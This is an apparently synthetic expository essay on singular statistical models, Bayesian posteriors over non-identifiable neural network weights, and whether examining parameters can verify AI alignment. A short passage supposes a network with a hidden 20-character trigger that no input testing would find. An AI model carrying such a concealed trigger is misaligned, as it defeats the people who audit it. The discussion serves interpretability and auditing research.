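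The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. With a flat prior, the idealised posterior has no curvature in at least one direction at every best parameter, so the normal distribution would be infinitely wide in that direction. A normal prior makes the calculation possible, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose a and b have independent standard normal priors and the log-likelihood from n observations is −n·a²b². The posterior peaks at the origin, where the likelihood contributes no curvature, so the Laplace approximation is simply the prior. It gives the product ab a standard deviation of 1, while the exact posterior with 10,000 observations gives about 0.006.

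### Likelihood-ratio tests

The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the best log-likelihoods of a larger and a smaller model. When the smaller model is true, and the larger is a regular model with one extra parameter, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of datasets.

This fails for a mixture in which a share p of the population has mean t and the rest has mean 0, both with variance 1. If the whole population has mean 0, every value of t fits when p = 0. The test uses the t that best fits the noise, and values of t that are far apart fit nearly unrelated features of it. Maximizing over t is therefore like taking the largest of m independent standard normal numbers, which is about √(2 log m). The range of t worth searching grows like √(log n), so m does too, and the square of the largest number is about 2 log √(log n) = log log n.

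Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, recount how statisticians established this. Hartigan proved that a quadratic approximation to the statistic grows without limit. In 1993, Bickel and Chernoff proved how fast the approximation grows, and in 2004, Liu and Shao completed the proof for the statistic itself. Liu and Shao's limiting formula puts the 5% threshold at about 5.2 for 10,000 observations and 5.6 for a million. The threshold passes 5.99, the usual value for two extra parameters, only at around a billion observations. Counting one extra parameter is a more serious mistake, because by the same formula the resulting threshold of 3.84 gives false alarms in about 10% of datasets of 10,000 observations.

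The faster growth in neural networks, of at least log n, has a similar cause. *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* considers networks with more tanh neurons than the true function needs. Two spare neurons with steep slopes can form a narrow bump anywhere along the input, and the number of bumps that fit side by side grows like a power of n. Even one spare neuron makes the statistic grow without limit, though the paper gives no rate for that case.

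These results rely on biases and unbounded weights. In the one-neuron model without a bias, the possible shapes range only from a straight line (b near zero) to a step (b very large), and the correlation between these two is 0.87. In this case, the statistic converges to a limiting distribution that is not chi-squared.

Shi and Drton study a test that avoids the problem by splitting the data. It uses one part to select the larger model's parameters and the other to compare the two models. If the smaller model is true, then under almost no conditions on the model, the likelihood ratio exceeds 20 in at most 5% of datasets. They prove that in this mixture the split test can detect departures that shrink at the same rate as those the ordinary test can detect.

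### A posterior shaped like a cross

Near the origin of the tanh model, K is proportional to a²b². An idealised posterior, which assumes a flat prior on a and b between −1 and 1 and ignores the randomness of the data, is proportional to exp(−n·a²b²). Most of its probability lies in a cross along the two axes. As n grows, the arms of the cross become thinner but not shorter.

| Observations | Probability of a beyond ±0.1 | 95% interval for a | Standard deviation of a | Standard deviation of ab |
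|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prior) | 90% | ±0.95 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 41% | ±0.76 | 0.30 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000,000 | 29% | ±0.67 | 0.25 | 0.00066 |

When the number of observations increases from 10,000 to a million, the uncertainty about the product *ab* falls by a factor of about ten, as it would in a regular model, but the uncertainty about *a* falls by only a sixth.

For a fixed value of a, the posterior confines b to a strip around zero with a width proportional to 1/(|a|√n), so the probability density of a is proportional to 1/|a|, except very close to zero. Integrating 1/a from 0.1 to 1 gives log 10, or 2.30. Integrating over the whole range from 0 to 1, with the correction near zero, gives ½ log n + 0.98, or 5.59 at n = 10,000. Dividing the first integral by the second gives the 41%. Because the second integral grows only like log n, reducing the share to 10% would take about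 10¹⁹ observations.

### Along a fibre, the posterior repeats the prior

All parameters on a fibre give the data the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies their prior densities by the same number and their relative probabilities never change. Suppose the true function is 0.5·tanh(2x) and the prior density is 99 times higher at (0.5, 2) than at (−0.5, −2). The posterior density will also be 99 times higher at (0.5, 2), however many observations are made.

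In the regression with a duplicated column, suppose that β₁ and β₂ have independent standard normal priors and that unlimited data fix their sum at 3. The data give no information about their difference, which keeps its prior distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41. Since β₁ is half of the sum plus half of the difference, its posterior has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71. This is narrower than the prior's standard deviation of 1 because the data have fixed the sum. The width of the remaining interval depends only on the prior, so if the priors had a standard deviation of 10, the posterior standard deviation of β₁ would be 7.1.

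In the cross-shaped posterior, a flat prior on a and b gives a non-uniform distribution along each fibre. If the function depends only on c = ab, each fibre is a hyperbola, and conditioning the flat prior on c gives a density proportional to 1/|a| for |a| between |c| and 1. At c = 0.005, 43% of the probability lies at |a| > 0.1. More data reduce this share only by moving c closer to zero, where the hyperbola extends to smaller values of |a|.

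### Label switching

Mixture models have a simpler kind of fibre, because swapping the labels of two populations doesn't change the distribution of the data. Suppose that 1,000 observations come from two equally large populations with variance 1 and means −2 and 2. If we know the shares and the variance, and fit the means μ₁ and μ₂ with the same prior for each, the posterior has two mirror-image peaks, near (−2, 2) and (2, −2).

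The posterior means of μ₁ and μ₂ are both 0. A model with these values describes a single population with a variance of 1 instead of the correct 5. The 95% interval for μ₁ runs from about −2.1 to 2.1, although almost none of the posterior lies between −1.8 and 1.8. Predictions are unaffected because both peaks give the same p(x|w).

With K populations there are K! copies of the posterior. The blog post *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* points out that proper priors (those that integrate to one) don't remove these copies, so the labels remain unidentified. The copies may not show up in computed results, because programs usually explore a posterior in small steps, and one that starts near (−2, 2) may never reach the other peak. It will then give sensible means of −2 and 2, but only because it missed half of the posterior.

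### Can a prior express knowledge about such parameters?

The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulties in the Bayesian approach". San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, call this sentence famous and trace the dispute around it. Gustafson, in *Concluding Thoughts*, reprints the rest of the passage, which is more careful. Lindley notes there that if a parameter does not appear in the likelihood, the data do not change its distribution given the other parameters. Its overall distribution can still change because we learn about the others, as happened with β₁. If the prior links the parameters strongly, the data can even provide a lot of information about the parameter missing from the likelihood.

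Kadane argued in 1975 that identification is a property of the likelihood and is the same for Bayesians and non-Bayesians. Poirier argued in 1998 that a Bayesian can always analyse a non-identified model with a proper prior. The two claims are compatible because a Bayesian can compute a posterior even when the likelihood does not distinguish between all parameter values.

San Martín and González accept that the posterior exists but object to reading it as evidence about the unidentified parameter. In their example, a clinic tests people for a disease and never learns who really has it. The share of positive tests is

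sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

where sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. The data determine this one number but not the three unknowns. If 30% of tests are positive, the prevalence could be 25% (with sensitivity and specificity both 90%) or 50% (with sensitivity 60% and specificity 100%). San Martín and González conclude that the posterior for prevalence gives information only about the share of positive tests.

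An estimate of a non-identifiable parameter can still be useful. Suppose earlier studies put a test's sensitivity and specificity at 90% each, with independent standard errors of 2 percentage points. If 30% of tests are then positive, the prevalence is probably between about 21% and 29%. Further tests will not narrow that range, so anyone who reports it should say that its width comes from uncertainty in the earlier studies.

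Watanabe raises a different objection, rejecting the older Bayesian idea that a prior represents personal belief. In a non-identifiable model, he argues, "each element of the parameter does not have any concrete meaning", so nobody can have prior knowledge about an individual weight in a network. He proposes treating the prior as part of the model instead. One chooses a convenient form, such as a normal distribution centred on zero, and tunes its width to minimise the free energy or an estimate of the prediction error, such as WAIC or cross-validation.

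Watanabe and Lindley differ on whether a prior represents somebody's beliefs, as Lindley's approach requires, or is a design choice to judge by its results. They don't disagree about the calculation, and Watanabe recommends Bayesian prediction for these models because it works well when the parameters are not identifiable.

Non-identifiability alone does not show that Watanabe is right. The parameters of the diagnostic test aren't identifiable, yet sensitivity has a concrete meaning, and doctors could measure it by testing patients whose disease a biopsy has confirmed. A hidden neuron's weight has no such independent meaning, which is a better reason to doubt that anyone has beliefs about it. People can still have beliefs about the function. Someone who expects the curve a·tanh(bx) to stay between −1 and 1 can use a prior that keeps a in that range. Many priors on the weights would express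 the same belief, so choosing among them remains a matter of convenience.

### Jeffreys' prior

Jeffreys' prior requires no beliefs about the parameters and gives the same answers in every smooth coordinate system, but it does not solve this problem. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, which is zero at singular parameters. In the tanh model, the density is proportional to |a|·|b|³ near the origin, so if the true function is zero, every correct parameter has zero prior density.

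This raises the learning coefficient from ½ to 1, which doubles the expected excess loss. In *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, Watanabe proves that λ is exactly d/2 under this prior for networks with one hidden layer that can match the truth. He concludes that Jeffreys' prior is useful for selecting a model but not for prediction. Its heavier penalty on unnecessary neurons may make the correct size easier to find. In his 2024 review, he mentions only that the prior worsens prediction, so his case against it is weaker for someone who wants to count neurons or populations.

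### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over all its weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) study what can be learned about individual weights from such a posterior. Their simplest network has M hidden neurons and no activation function, so its output is βx, where β is the sum over the neurons of each one's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. The weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance τ².

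Suppose that the data determine β exactly. Flipping the signs of both weights in a pair leaves the posterior density unchanged, so every weight has a posterior mean of zero. Each weight's posterior variance differs from the prior variance τ² by an amount that shrinks like 1/M², and the covariance between the two weights in a pair is β/M. With τ = 1, β = 1 and M = 100, that covariance is 0.01. The posterior of any one weight is almost the same as its prior, even though we know the function exactly. Kobialka and colleagues call this prior conformity.

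In ReLU networks, the prior also affects the arbitrary scale of each neuron. For a neuron that computes 6·relu(x), a normal prior with the same variance for the incoming and outgoing weights favours 2.45 and 2.45 over 1 and 6, because the sum of squares is smaller. A narrow interval around 2.45 would therefore reflect the prior, since weights of 1 and 6 fit the data equally well. When several neurons can together compute the same function as one, the prior does not determine how much each contributes. Kobialka and colleagues derive a symmetric Dirichlet distribution for these shares, which treats all the copies alike.

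Researchers approximate these posteriors by sampling from them or by fitting a simpler distribution. Symmetries slow samplers because each solution has many equivalent copies. Two runs can settle in different copies and differ in every weight while their predictions match. However, spare neurons can make sampling easier. Kobialka and colleagues drew 10 million samples from a small and a large network on the same task, and found that the large network's posterior was less fragmented. They suggest this helps explain the recent success of sampling methods.

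The most common simpler distribution gives each weight an independent normal distribution. Fitting this distribution is called mean-field variational inference, which *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts with a method that allows correlations between weights. "Singular" in that title refers to a posterior confined to low-rank weight matrices. For the cross-shaped posterior, the best mean-field approximation gives a and b standard deviations of 0.084 each at 10,000 observations, compared with the exact value of 0.30, and 0.027 at a million, compared with 0.25. At a million observations, it gives each parameter only a 0.02% probability of lying beyond ±0.1, compared with 29% under the exact posterior.

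The same approximation is quite accurate about the function. At 10,000 observations, it gives the product ab a standard deviation of 0.0071, compared with an exact value of 0.0064. It also gives the correct mean of zero for a, because it has the same sign symmetry as the exact posterior. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (Marks and Paccagnan, 2026) develops a general theory of when an approximation inherits such symmetries and which statistics it then gets right. The correct mean is not very informative here, since the symmetry makes it zero whatever the data are.

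Variational approximations can also make predictions worse. Kobialka and colleagues cite Trippe and Turner (2017), who warned that enlarging a network can make its variational approximation perform worse. Watanabe suggests judging such approximations by their free energy. The variational free energy exceeds the exact free energy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximation and the posterior, and in singular models the two free energies can have different coefficients of log n. For the Laplace approximation, *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) addresses the arbitrary scale of ReLU neurons.

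### Uncertainty about functions

If intervals for weights mostly repeat the prior, it seems better to report uncertainty about the network's outputs. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, argues that this omits some epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack of knowledge. People often assume that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with enough data, but it can persist in the weights. For example, suppose a ReLU network has two neurons with incoming weights of 2 and 4. Even with unlimited data and a prior that settles the scales, the posterior gives each ordering a probability of one half. The first neuron's incoming weight then has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, although the variance of the output is zero. Rügamer proposes a measure that includes the variance of the weights to capture this remaining uncertainty.

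When the goal is prediction, there is little reason to count uncertainty about which neuron carries which label, because it concerns only the network itself. This uncertainty matters to somebody who wants to interpret neuron 1, and Rügamer's measure indicates that the data cannot determine that neuron's weight.

Uncertainty about functions also depends on the inputs. In the regression with the duplicated column, the prediction for a house with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 was 3 + β₂. With standard normal priors and unlimited data from the old spreadsheet, this prediction has mean 4.5 and standard deviation 0.71. Points on the same old fibre give different predictions for the new house, so a method that kept only one point from each fibre would be overconfident about it.

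Removing the symmetries can still leave more than one explanation of the data. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) finds several distinct peaks in the distribution of a network's predictions. These peaks correspond to different functions, so a report of the network's uncertainty should include them all.

### Truths close to a singularity

A true function is rarely exactly zero, but whether regular theory applies in practice still depends on the sample size. The same true function can be practically singular in a small dataset and nearly regular in a large one. In *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, Watanabe and Amari measure the distance from the singularity by r = √(2nK), where n is the number of observations and K is the divergence from the true function to the zero function. For a true function of 0.01·tanh(2x), r is about 0.7 at 10,000 observations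 and 7 at a million.

Their model is

y = a·(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)) + noise

where the e's are fixed, uncorrelated functions. It can represent the same functions as an ordinary regression with N coefficients wⱼ = abⱼ, for which the expected excess loss is N/(2n). With the extra parameter a and a smooth prior that treats all directions of b alike, the excess loss is only 1/(2n) if the truth is exactly zero. Far from zero, it is approximately

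(N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/r²)/(2n)

For N of 4 or more, this model predicts better than the ordinary regression at every distance. It predicts worse for N = 2 when r exceeds about 2.8, and for N = 3 when r is between about 3.8 and 6.8.

Since both models contain the same functions, the difference must come from the prior. A smooth prior on a and b makes the density of the coefficients w proportional to 1/‖w‖^(N−1) near zero, where ‖w‖ is their overall size. This pulls estimates towards zero, which helps if the true coefficients are close to zero and can hurt if they are somewhat further away.

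The usual correction for overfitting also changes near the singularity. For N = 5, AIC would add 10/(2n) to the training loss. At r = 6, the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data is about 9.3/(2n), according to Watanabe and Amari's approximations.

Model selection can produce larger errors than that. If r stays fixed while n grows, selecting by free energy eventually gives the zero function, however large r is. At N = 5 and r = 6, the zero function has an excess loss of 36/(2n), compared with about 4.8/(2n) for the larger model. Someone who selects a model this way would then conclude that the effect is absent, even though including it considerably improves the predictions.

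## Watanabe's argument against explaining a model by its parameters

Watanabe's objection to priors rests on his claim that the individual weights of a network have no concrete meaning. He also uses this claim to argue that nobody can check AI alignment by examining a neural network's parameters. He describes alignment as AI working without deviating from its designer's intention. He presents the difficulty of checking this as a problem to solve, not as a reason to abandon neural networks. The layered structure that causes the problem also lets neural networks approximate complicated functions efficiently.

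His argument has five steps:

1. In an identifiable model, "the role of the parameter is uniquely determined".
2. Examining the parameter can therefore show why the model gives a certain output for a certain input.
3. In a singular model, the role of the parameter is not uniquely determined.
4. Merging equivalent parameters does not solve this.
5. Examining the parameter of a singular model therefore cannot show whether its learning followed the designer's intention.

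The conclusion doesn't follow from the other steps as they stand. Steps 1 and 2 make a determined role sufficient for an explanation, but the conclusion requires it to be necessary. The argument also shifts from why a model gives an output to whether its learning went as intended. Someone could explain every output of a network and still not know why training produced that network.

Step 3 contains a smaller error, because it replaces "not identifiable" with "singular". The normal model with mean θ³ is singular at θ = 0, yet its parameter is uniquely determined. The error makes little difference for neural networks, which are usually both singular and not identifiable. *The Loss Kernel* (2025), a paper on interpreting networks, counts almost every architecture as singular because the parameter map is not one-to-one.

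### Identifiable parameters that explain little

Suppose a city fits the model

damage = β × crews + noise

to its records of past fires. Each extra fire crew really reduces the damage by $2,000, and each extra unit of fire size adds $5,000. But dispatchers send more crews to bigger fires, so a fire with one more crew is on average 0.6 units larger. The model leaves out fire size, so with enough data β settles at −2,000 + 0.6 × 5,000 = 1,000.

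This model is identifiable, and β explains its predictions. If it predicts $3,000 more damage for one fire than for another, that is because the first had three more crews. But anyone who interprets β as the effect of sending a crew will conclude that firefighters cause damage. So identifiability can make a parameter informative about the model but not about the world.

In a large model, even an identifiable parameter may not explain the output. Dahlgren and colleagues proved that in certain residual networks, a generic parameter is the only one that produces its function. Such a network with 50 blocks of width 1,000 has about 50 million weights and biases. The function determines all of them, but a doctor would not learn from a list of 50 million numbers why the network had classified a tumour as benign.

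*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this gap using three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr. The implementation level covers the weights and the arithmetic, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and what its intermediate quantities represent, and the computational level covers the goal and why the procedure achieves it. Researchers know essentially everything about a network at the implementation level but lack understanding at the other two. Identifiability guarantees only that the function determines the numbers at the implementation level.

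### Estimates and artefacts

The economist in Koopmans's market uses a spreadsheet to estimate the slope of a demand curve that exists outside the computer. If two slopes fit the records equally well, the estimate may be wrong. An auditor of a neural network, by contrast, is studying the network itself, and can read its weights from a file instead of inferring them from outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers can measure every intermediate result exactly and change any part of the network as precisely as they like.

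The statement that "the role of the parameter is not uniquely determined" can mean two things. It can mean that neither the data nor even the whole function determines which parameter a network has, which the mathematics supports. It can also mean that even when we have the parameter, there is no fact about what its parts do. That would rule out explaining a model by its parameters, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

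A network that somebody writes by hand shows the difference. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is too hot. The designer wants a penalty that rises by 1 for each degree of error in either direction, and by 3 for each degree beyond the fifth. She writes

y = relu(x) + relu(−x) + 2·relu(x − 5) + 2·relu(−x − 5)

and then shuffles the four neurons before giving the file to an auditor.

There are 24 possible orders, and no amount of input–output data would reveal the original one. But the auditor can still work out what each neuron does. A neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and a bias of −5 switches on when the room is more than 5 degrees too hot, wherever it appears in the list. At x = 7 the output is 11, of which relu(x) contributes 7 and 2·relu(x − 5) contributes 4. The auditor can also compare these neurons with the designer's specification and confirm that they match. So people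 can explain the outputs of a non-identifiable model by examining its parameter, at least when it has only four neurons. (Nobody trained this network, so the example leaves open what an auditor could find out about learning.)

Some details of the file still don't help explain the model, such as the arbitrary scale of each neuron. If the designer had written 0.02·relu(100x − 500) instead of 2·relu(x − 5), a sensible auditor would still report only that the neuron switches on at x = 5 and then adds 2 per degree.

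The same reasoning applies to spare neurons. When two tanh neurons together compute 0.5·tanh(2x), their weights determine how much each contributes, but the function alone does not. For example, if both incoming weights are 2 and the outgoing weights are 0.2 and 0.3, the first neuron supplies 40% of the output, and removing it would reduce the output by that much.

### The same function by different means

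Shuffling and rescaling leave the method of calculation alone, but other equivalents change it. In the temperature network, the last two terms are equal to

2·relu(5 − x) + 2·relu(x + 5) − 20

for every x, so we can substitute one pair of neurons for the other and add the −20 as an output bias. The output at x = 7 is still 11, but it is now 7 + 24 − 20 instead of 7 + 4. In the original network, one neuron stays off until the room is 5 degrees too hot. In the new one, the neuron with the same threshold is on until that point and then switches off. Removing the original neuron lowers the output at x = 7 from 11 to 7 and has no effect at x = 0. Removing its replacement has no effect at x = 7 and lowers the output at x = 0 from 0 to −10.

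A lookup table and an algorithm differ more. Suppose one program multiplies whole numbers below 100 by looking up the answer in a table of 10,000 products, and another uses long multiplication. Both give 888 for 37 × 24. The first finds 888 stored in row 37, column 24, while the second calculates 37 × 20 = 740 and 37 × 4 = 148, then adds them. Corrupting one entry in the first program's table makes one product wrong, but corrupting the entry for a 7 in the first number times a 4 in the second, in the other program's table of single-digit products, makes 361 products wrong.

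The two programs compute the same function by different mechanisms, so an explanation can give the right outputs but misdescribe how a program produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. The explanation "It does long multiplication" is behaviourally faithful to both programs but explanatorily faithful only to the second.

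*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares real networks that differ in this way. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a single image shows the network's output for every pixel. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave the same architecture new random weights and trained them by gradient descent until the network drew effectively the same skull.

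They then varied single weights. In the bred network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and most changes preserve the symmetry of the face. In the trained network, they report, changing any weight just distorts the picture, and the two halves become symmetric only at the output layer. To check whether the choice of coordinates was hiding order in the trained network, they also changed the weights along random directions in weight space, and found the same contrast. The evidence comes from a few small networks that each draw one picture, but it shows that examining parameters can reveal differences that the outputs do not.

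These examples also matter for step 4, which merges equivalent parameters. Watanabe rejects the merger because it fails at singular points. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) finds a related failure even when one merges only parameters related by a symmetry, and notes that such points are built into overparametrised networks. But even if the geometry were smooth, merging all parameters that give the same function would be a mistake for someone who wants to know the mechanism, because it would treat the lookup table and the algorithm as the same object. Merging only shuffled and rescaled copies would keep them distinct.

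### Agreement on the training data only

The discussion so far concerns networks that agree on all inputs. Training does not guarantee this, because two networks can agree on all the training data and still compute different functions. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that if the data are values of |x| for x between −1 and 1, a repeating triangle wave fits them as well as |x| does. At x = 2, however, |x| gives 2 and the wave gives 0.

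They compared a hand-written ReLU network, which computes |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x), with networks they trained on samples of |x|. The hand-written network is correct for every input, but they say most of the trained ones do not generalise systematically outside the training interval.

Lehman and Stanley also found a difference within that interval. They retrained both kinds of network on positive inputs only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and then measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-written network lost much less accuracy on those inputs if the slope changed in small steps. Its advantage disappeared when they retrained it on a saw-tooth wave, which is unrelated to symmetry. So networks with the same outputs can respond differently to further training, and knowing the mechanism helps to predict how.

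If two networks differ only on inputs that nobody has tried, examining their weights may be the only practical way to detect the difference. Suppose a network behaves normally unless a text contains a particular string of 20 characters. An ordinary keyboard can produce about 4 × 10³⁹ strings of that length, so finding the string by trial is hopeless. The response to the string must come from the weights, although finding it there may also be very hard.

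### Equivalent descriptions in physics

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory if a rival theory fits the evidence equally well. In physics, some rivals differ only in how they describe the same facts. Adding 1,000 volts to the potential at every point of an electrical circuit changes none of the currents, because currents depend only on differences in potential. Physicists call the free choice of such a constant a choice of gauge, and philosophers call extra detail like the absolute value of the potential surplus structure.

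Whether the order of the neurons or the scale of a ReLU neuron counts as surplus structure depends on which interventions we consider. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) applies the idea of gauge to learned representations, and distinguishes those that only give the same outputs from those that also respond alike to interventions. The two versions of the temperature network give the same outputs but respond differently to interventions. Removing 2·relu(x − 5) has the same effect as removing 0.02·relu(100x − 500). But if a training step adds 0.1 to the incoming weight, the contribution at x = 7 rises from 4 to 5.4 in the first version and to 4.014 in the second. The scale therefore matters to an engineer who continues the training, though it is surplus for an auditor who removes whole neurons.

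In a harder case from classical mechanics, Lagrangian mechanics describes a pendulum by its position and velocity, while Hamiltonian mechanics uses its position and momentum. Both predict the same motion, and philosophers disagree about whether they are two statements of one theory or two theories about what the world contains. Observing pendulums cannot settle this disagreement, but an auditor can open the files of two networks and see which calculations each one performs, so the case from physics lends little support to Watanabe's conclusion.

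### What the training data did not choose

Watanabe's argument is much stronger if we read it literally, as a claim about learning. In the earlier regression, floor area appears in two identical columns and the software returns the coefficients (3, 0). We can see from the 0 that the model does not use the second column. But the model did not learn this from the data, because the 0 came from a convention in the software. If the designer communicates her intention only through the data, the 0 is no evidence that the model learned what she intended.

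The skull networks have the same problem on a larger scale. The same picture could come from a mechanism that represents the picture's symmetry once or from a patchwork that reproduces each half separately. Gradient descent produced the patchwork, although the pixels did not require it. An auditor who asks why the network has a particular neuron may find no better explanation than the random starting weights.

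Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani, in *Programs as Singularities*, give a reason to qualify this reply. The data never change the relative probability of two exactly equivalent parameters, but each is surrounded by parameters that are only nearly equivalent, and the data can rule these out at different rates. Suppose two programs both compute the true function and have learning coefficients of 1 and 2. By the free energy formula, the odds of the first program's neighbourhood against the second's grow roughly in proportion to the number of observations, so they are about 100 times higher at a million observations than at 10,000. A Bayesian posterior can therefore assign more probability to one mechanism than to another even though their outputs are identical.

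Murfet and Troiani study programs whose instructions a computer may misread with some probability, which turns a discrete program into a point in a continuous space. How the loss changes near that point depends on which misreadings change the output. One of their programs checks whether a string of one or two letters contains an A. Only 4 of the 30 independent directions in which its code can vary affect the loss to second order. Murfet and Troiani also show that building error correction into a program puts an upper bound on its learning coefficient.

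Something more than chance, such as tolerance of small errors, can therefore explain a feature of the mechanism. But a preference for error tolerance does not favor one shuffled copy over another, because their surroundings are identical. The designer also may not have wanted the most error-tolerant mechanism. The result is about Bayesian posteriors, which networks trained by gradient descent need not follow.

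### Do trained networks lie near singular regions?

Watanabe could also reply that theorems about generic parameters describe networks with random weights, while training leads to special parameter values. This matters even when a network is only close to singular. Suppose two tanh neurons have incoming weights of 2 and 2.001. Shifting 0.1 of outgoing weight from one to the other changes the output by at most about 0.00002. With noise of variance 1, the expected difference in log-likelihood would reach 1 only after at least four billion observations. The weights are identifiable up to symmetry, but in practice the data do not determine how the outgoing weight is divided between the two neurons.

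Some evidence suggests that training leads to such places. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and compared the weights of neurons within each layer. In several layers they found large clusters of neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights were nearly identical. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons.

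They attribute the clusters to noise in training, which arises because each step is estimated from a small batch of examples. Two neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights change identically at every step, so they stay the same. If the neurons are only similar, the noise in the difference between them is roughly proportional to that difference. Noise proportional to a quantity tends to shrink it. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. When this effect is stronger than the loss gradient's tendency to separate the neurons, they merge.

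The evidence from small regression networks is more mixed. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found that 10% to 30% of training runs ended with exactly duplicated incoming weights if the neurons had no biases. Adding biases eliminated almost all of these cases. But many networks with biases entered "channels", where two neurons' incoming weights converge while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Graziani's pair of tanh neurons, with outgoing weights of 1/t and −1/t, behaves this way as t shrinks towards 0. Once t is small, halving it doubles both outgoing weights but hardly changes the output. Describing either neuron as having a huge effect of its own would be misleading, since the two almost cancel.

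*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) states more generally, as background and without testing it, that gradient descent tends to reach parameters with many directions that barely affect the loss. Testing this can be hard even in simple networks. For the tanh networks with one hidden layer considered in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023), an efficient algorithm can find the smallest network that computes exactly the same function as a given one. But deciding whether a network's parameters are close to those of a network that could be compressed to a given smaller size is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for every case.

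Many trained networks therefore plausibly lie near singular regions, although the experiments used image classifiers and small regression networks, not large language models. This strengthens Watanabe's point about individual weights more than his conclusion about explanation, because an auditor who finds 50 nearly identical neurons can treat them as one and add up their outgoing weights. The auditor can also describe the two neurons in a channel by what they compute together.

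### The argument that stands

A narrower version of Watanabe's argument survives these objections:

1. A network's outputs on all inputs determine its parameter only up to a fibre, and its outputs on the training data can determine even less.
2. The parameters on one fibre may be shuffled or rescaled copies of each other, or they may compute the function in different ways.
3. The training data do not fully determine which of them training produces. The starting weights, the training method and any penalty or prior also affect the result.
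4. A feature that varies along the fibre is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network learned what the designer meant the data to teach.

Suppose the temperature network had been trained rather than designed. An auditor who examined its weights could correctly report that one neuron switches on when the room is more than 5 degrees too hot. The auditor could not conclude that the data had taught the network to detect hot rooms, because a neuron that switches off at the same temperature would have worked equally well. But the penalty becomes steeper at 5 degrees in both versions, so the training data did teach the network this change in steepness if they covered that range.

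## Whether explanations of a network's inner workings are unique

An auditor can explain the temperature network because it has only four neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do the same for networks that nobody wrote by hand, some of which have billions of weights. They look for an algorithm that people can understand and that follows the network's calculation step by step. A full explanation has to state the algorithm and where in the network each step happens.

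Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether explanations of a network's inner workings are unique. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. Even when we know every weight in a network, several incompatible explanations of it might pass the same tests. This problem differs from the one Watanabe describes, in which different weights fit the same data.

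### One network, two readings

XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. This network computes it:

y = 3·relu(x₁ + x₂) − 4·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppose we want to explain the network in terms of logic gates, whose values are only 0 and 1. We have to decide which activations of each neuron count as 1. If any positive value counts as 1 for the first neuron, it computes OR (at least one input is 1). If only 1.5 counts as 1 for the second, it computes AND (both inputs are 1). The output is then "OR but not AND", which is XOR. But we could just as well count only the value 2 as 1 for the first neuron and any positive value as 1 for the second. Then the first neuron computes AND, the second computes OR, and "OR but not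 AND" still gives the right output for all four inputs.

An intervention can distinguish between these readings. We run the network on (0, 0) but overwrite the second neuron with 0.5, its value on (0, 1). If that neuron computes OR, this turns OR on while AND stays off, so the output should be 1. The output is actually −2, which counts as 0 if we put the cut-off at ½. This result fits the reading in which the first neuron computes OR and the second computes AND, because 0.5 in the second neuron then still means 0 and the output should stay at 0. That reading also passes every other swap of this kind.

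### An exhaustive search

More than one explanation often passes such tests. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check huge numbers of candidate explanations, following the two strategies that interpretability researchers use. In the first, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself and then interpret its parts. In the second, they propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's steps should.

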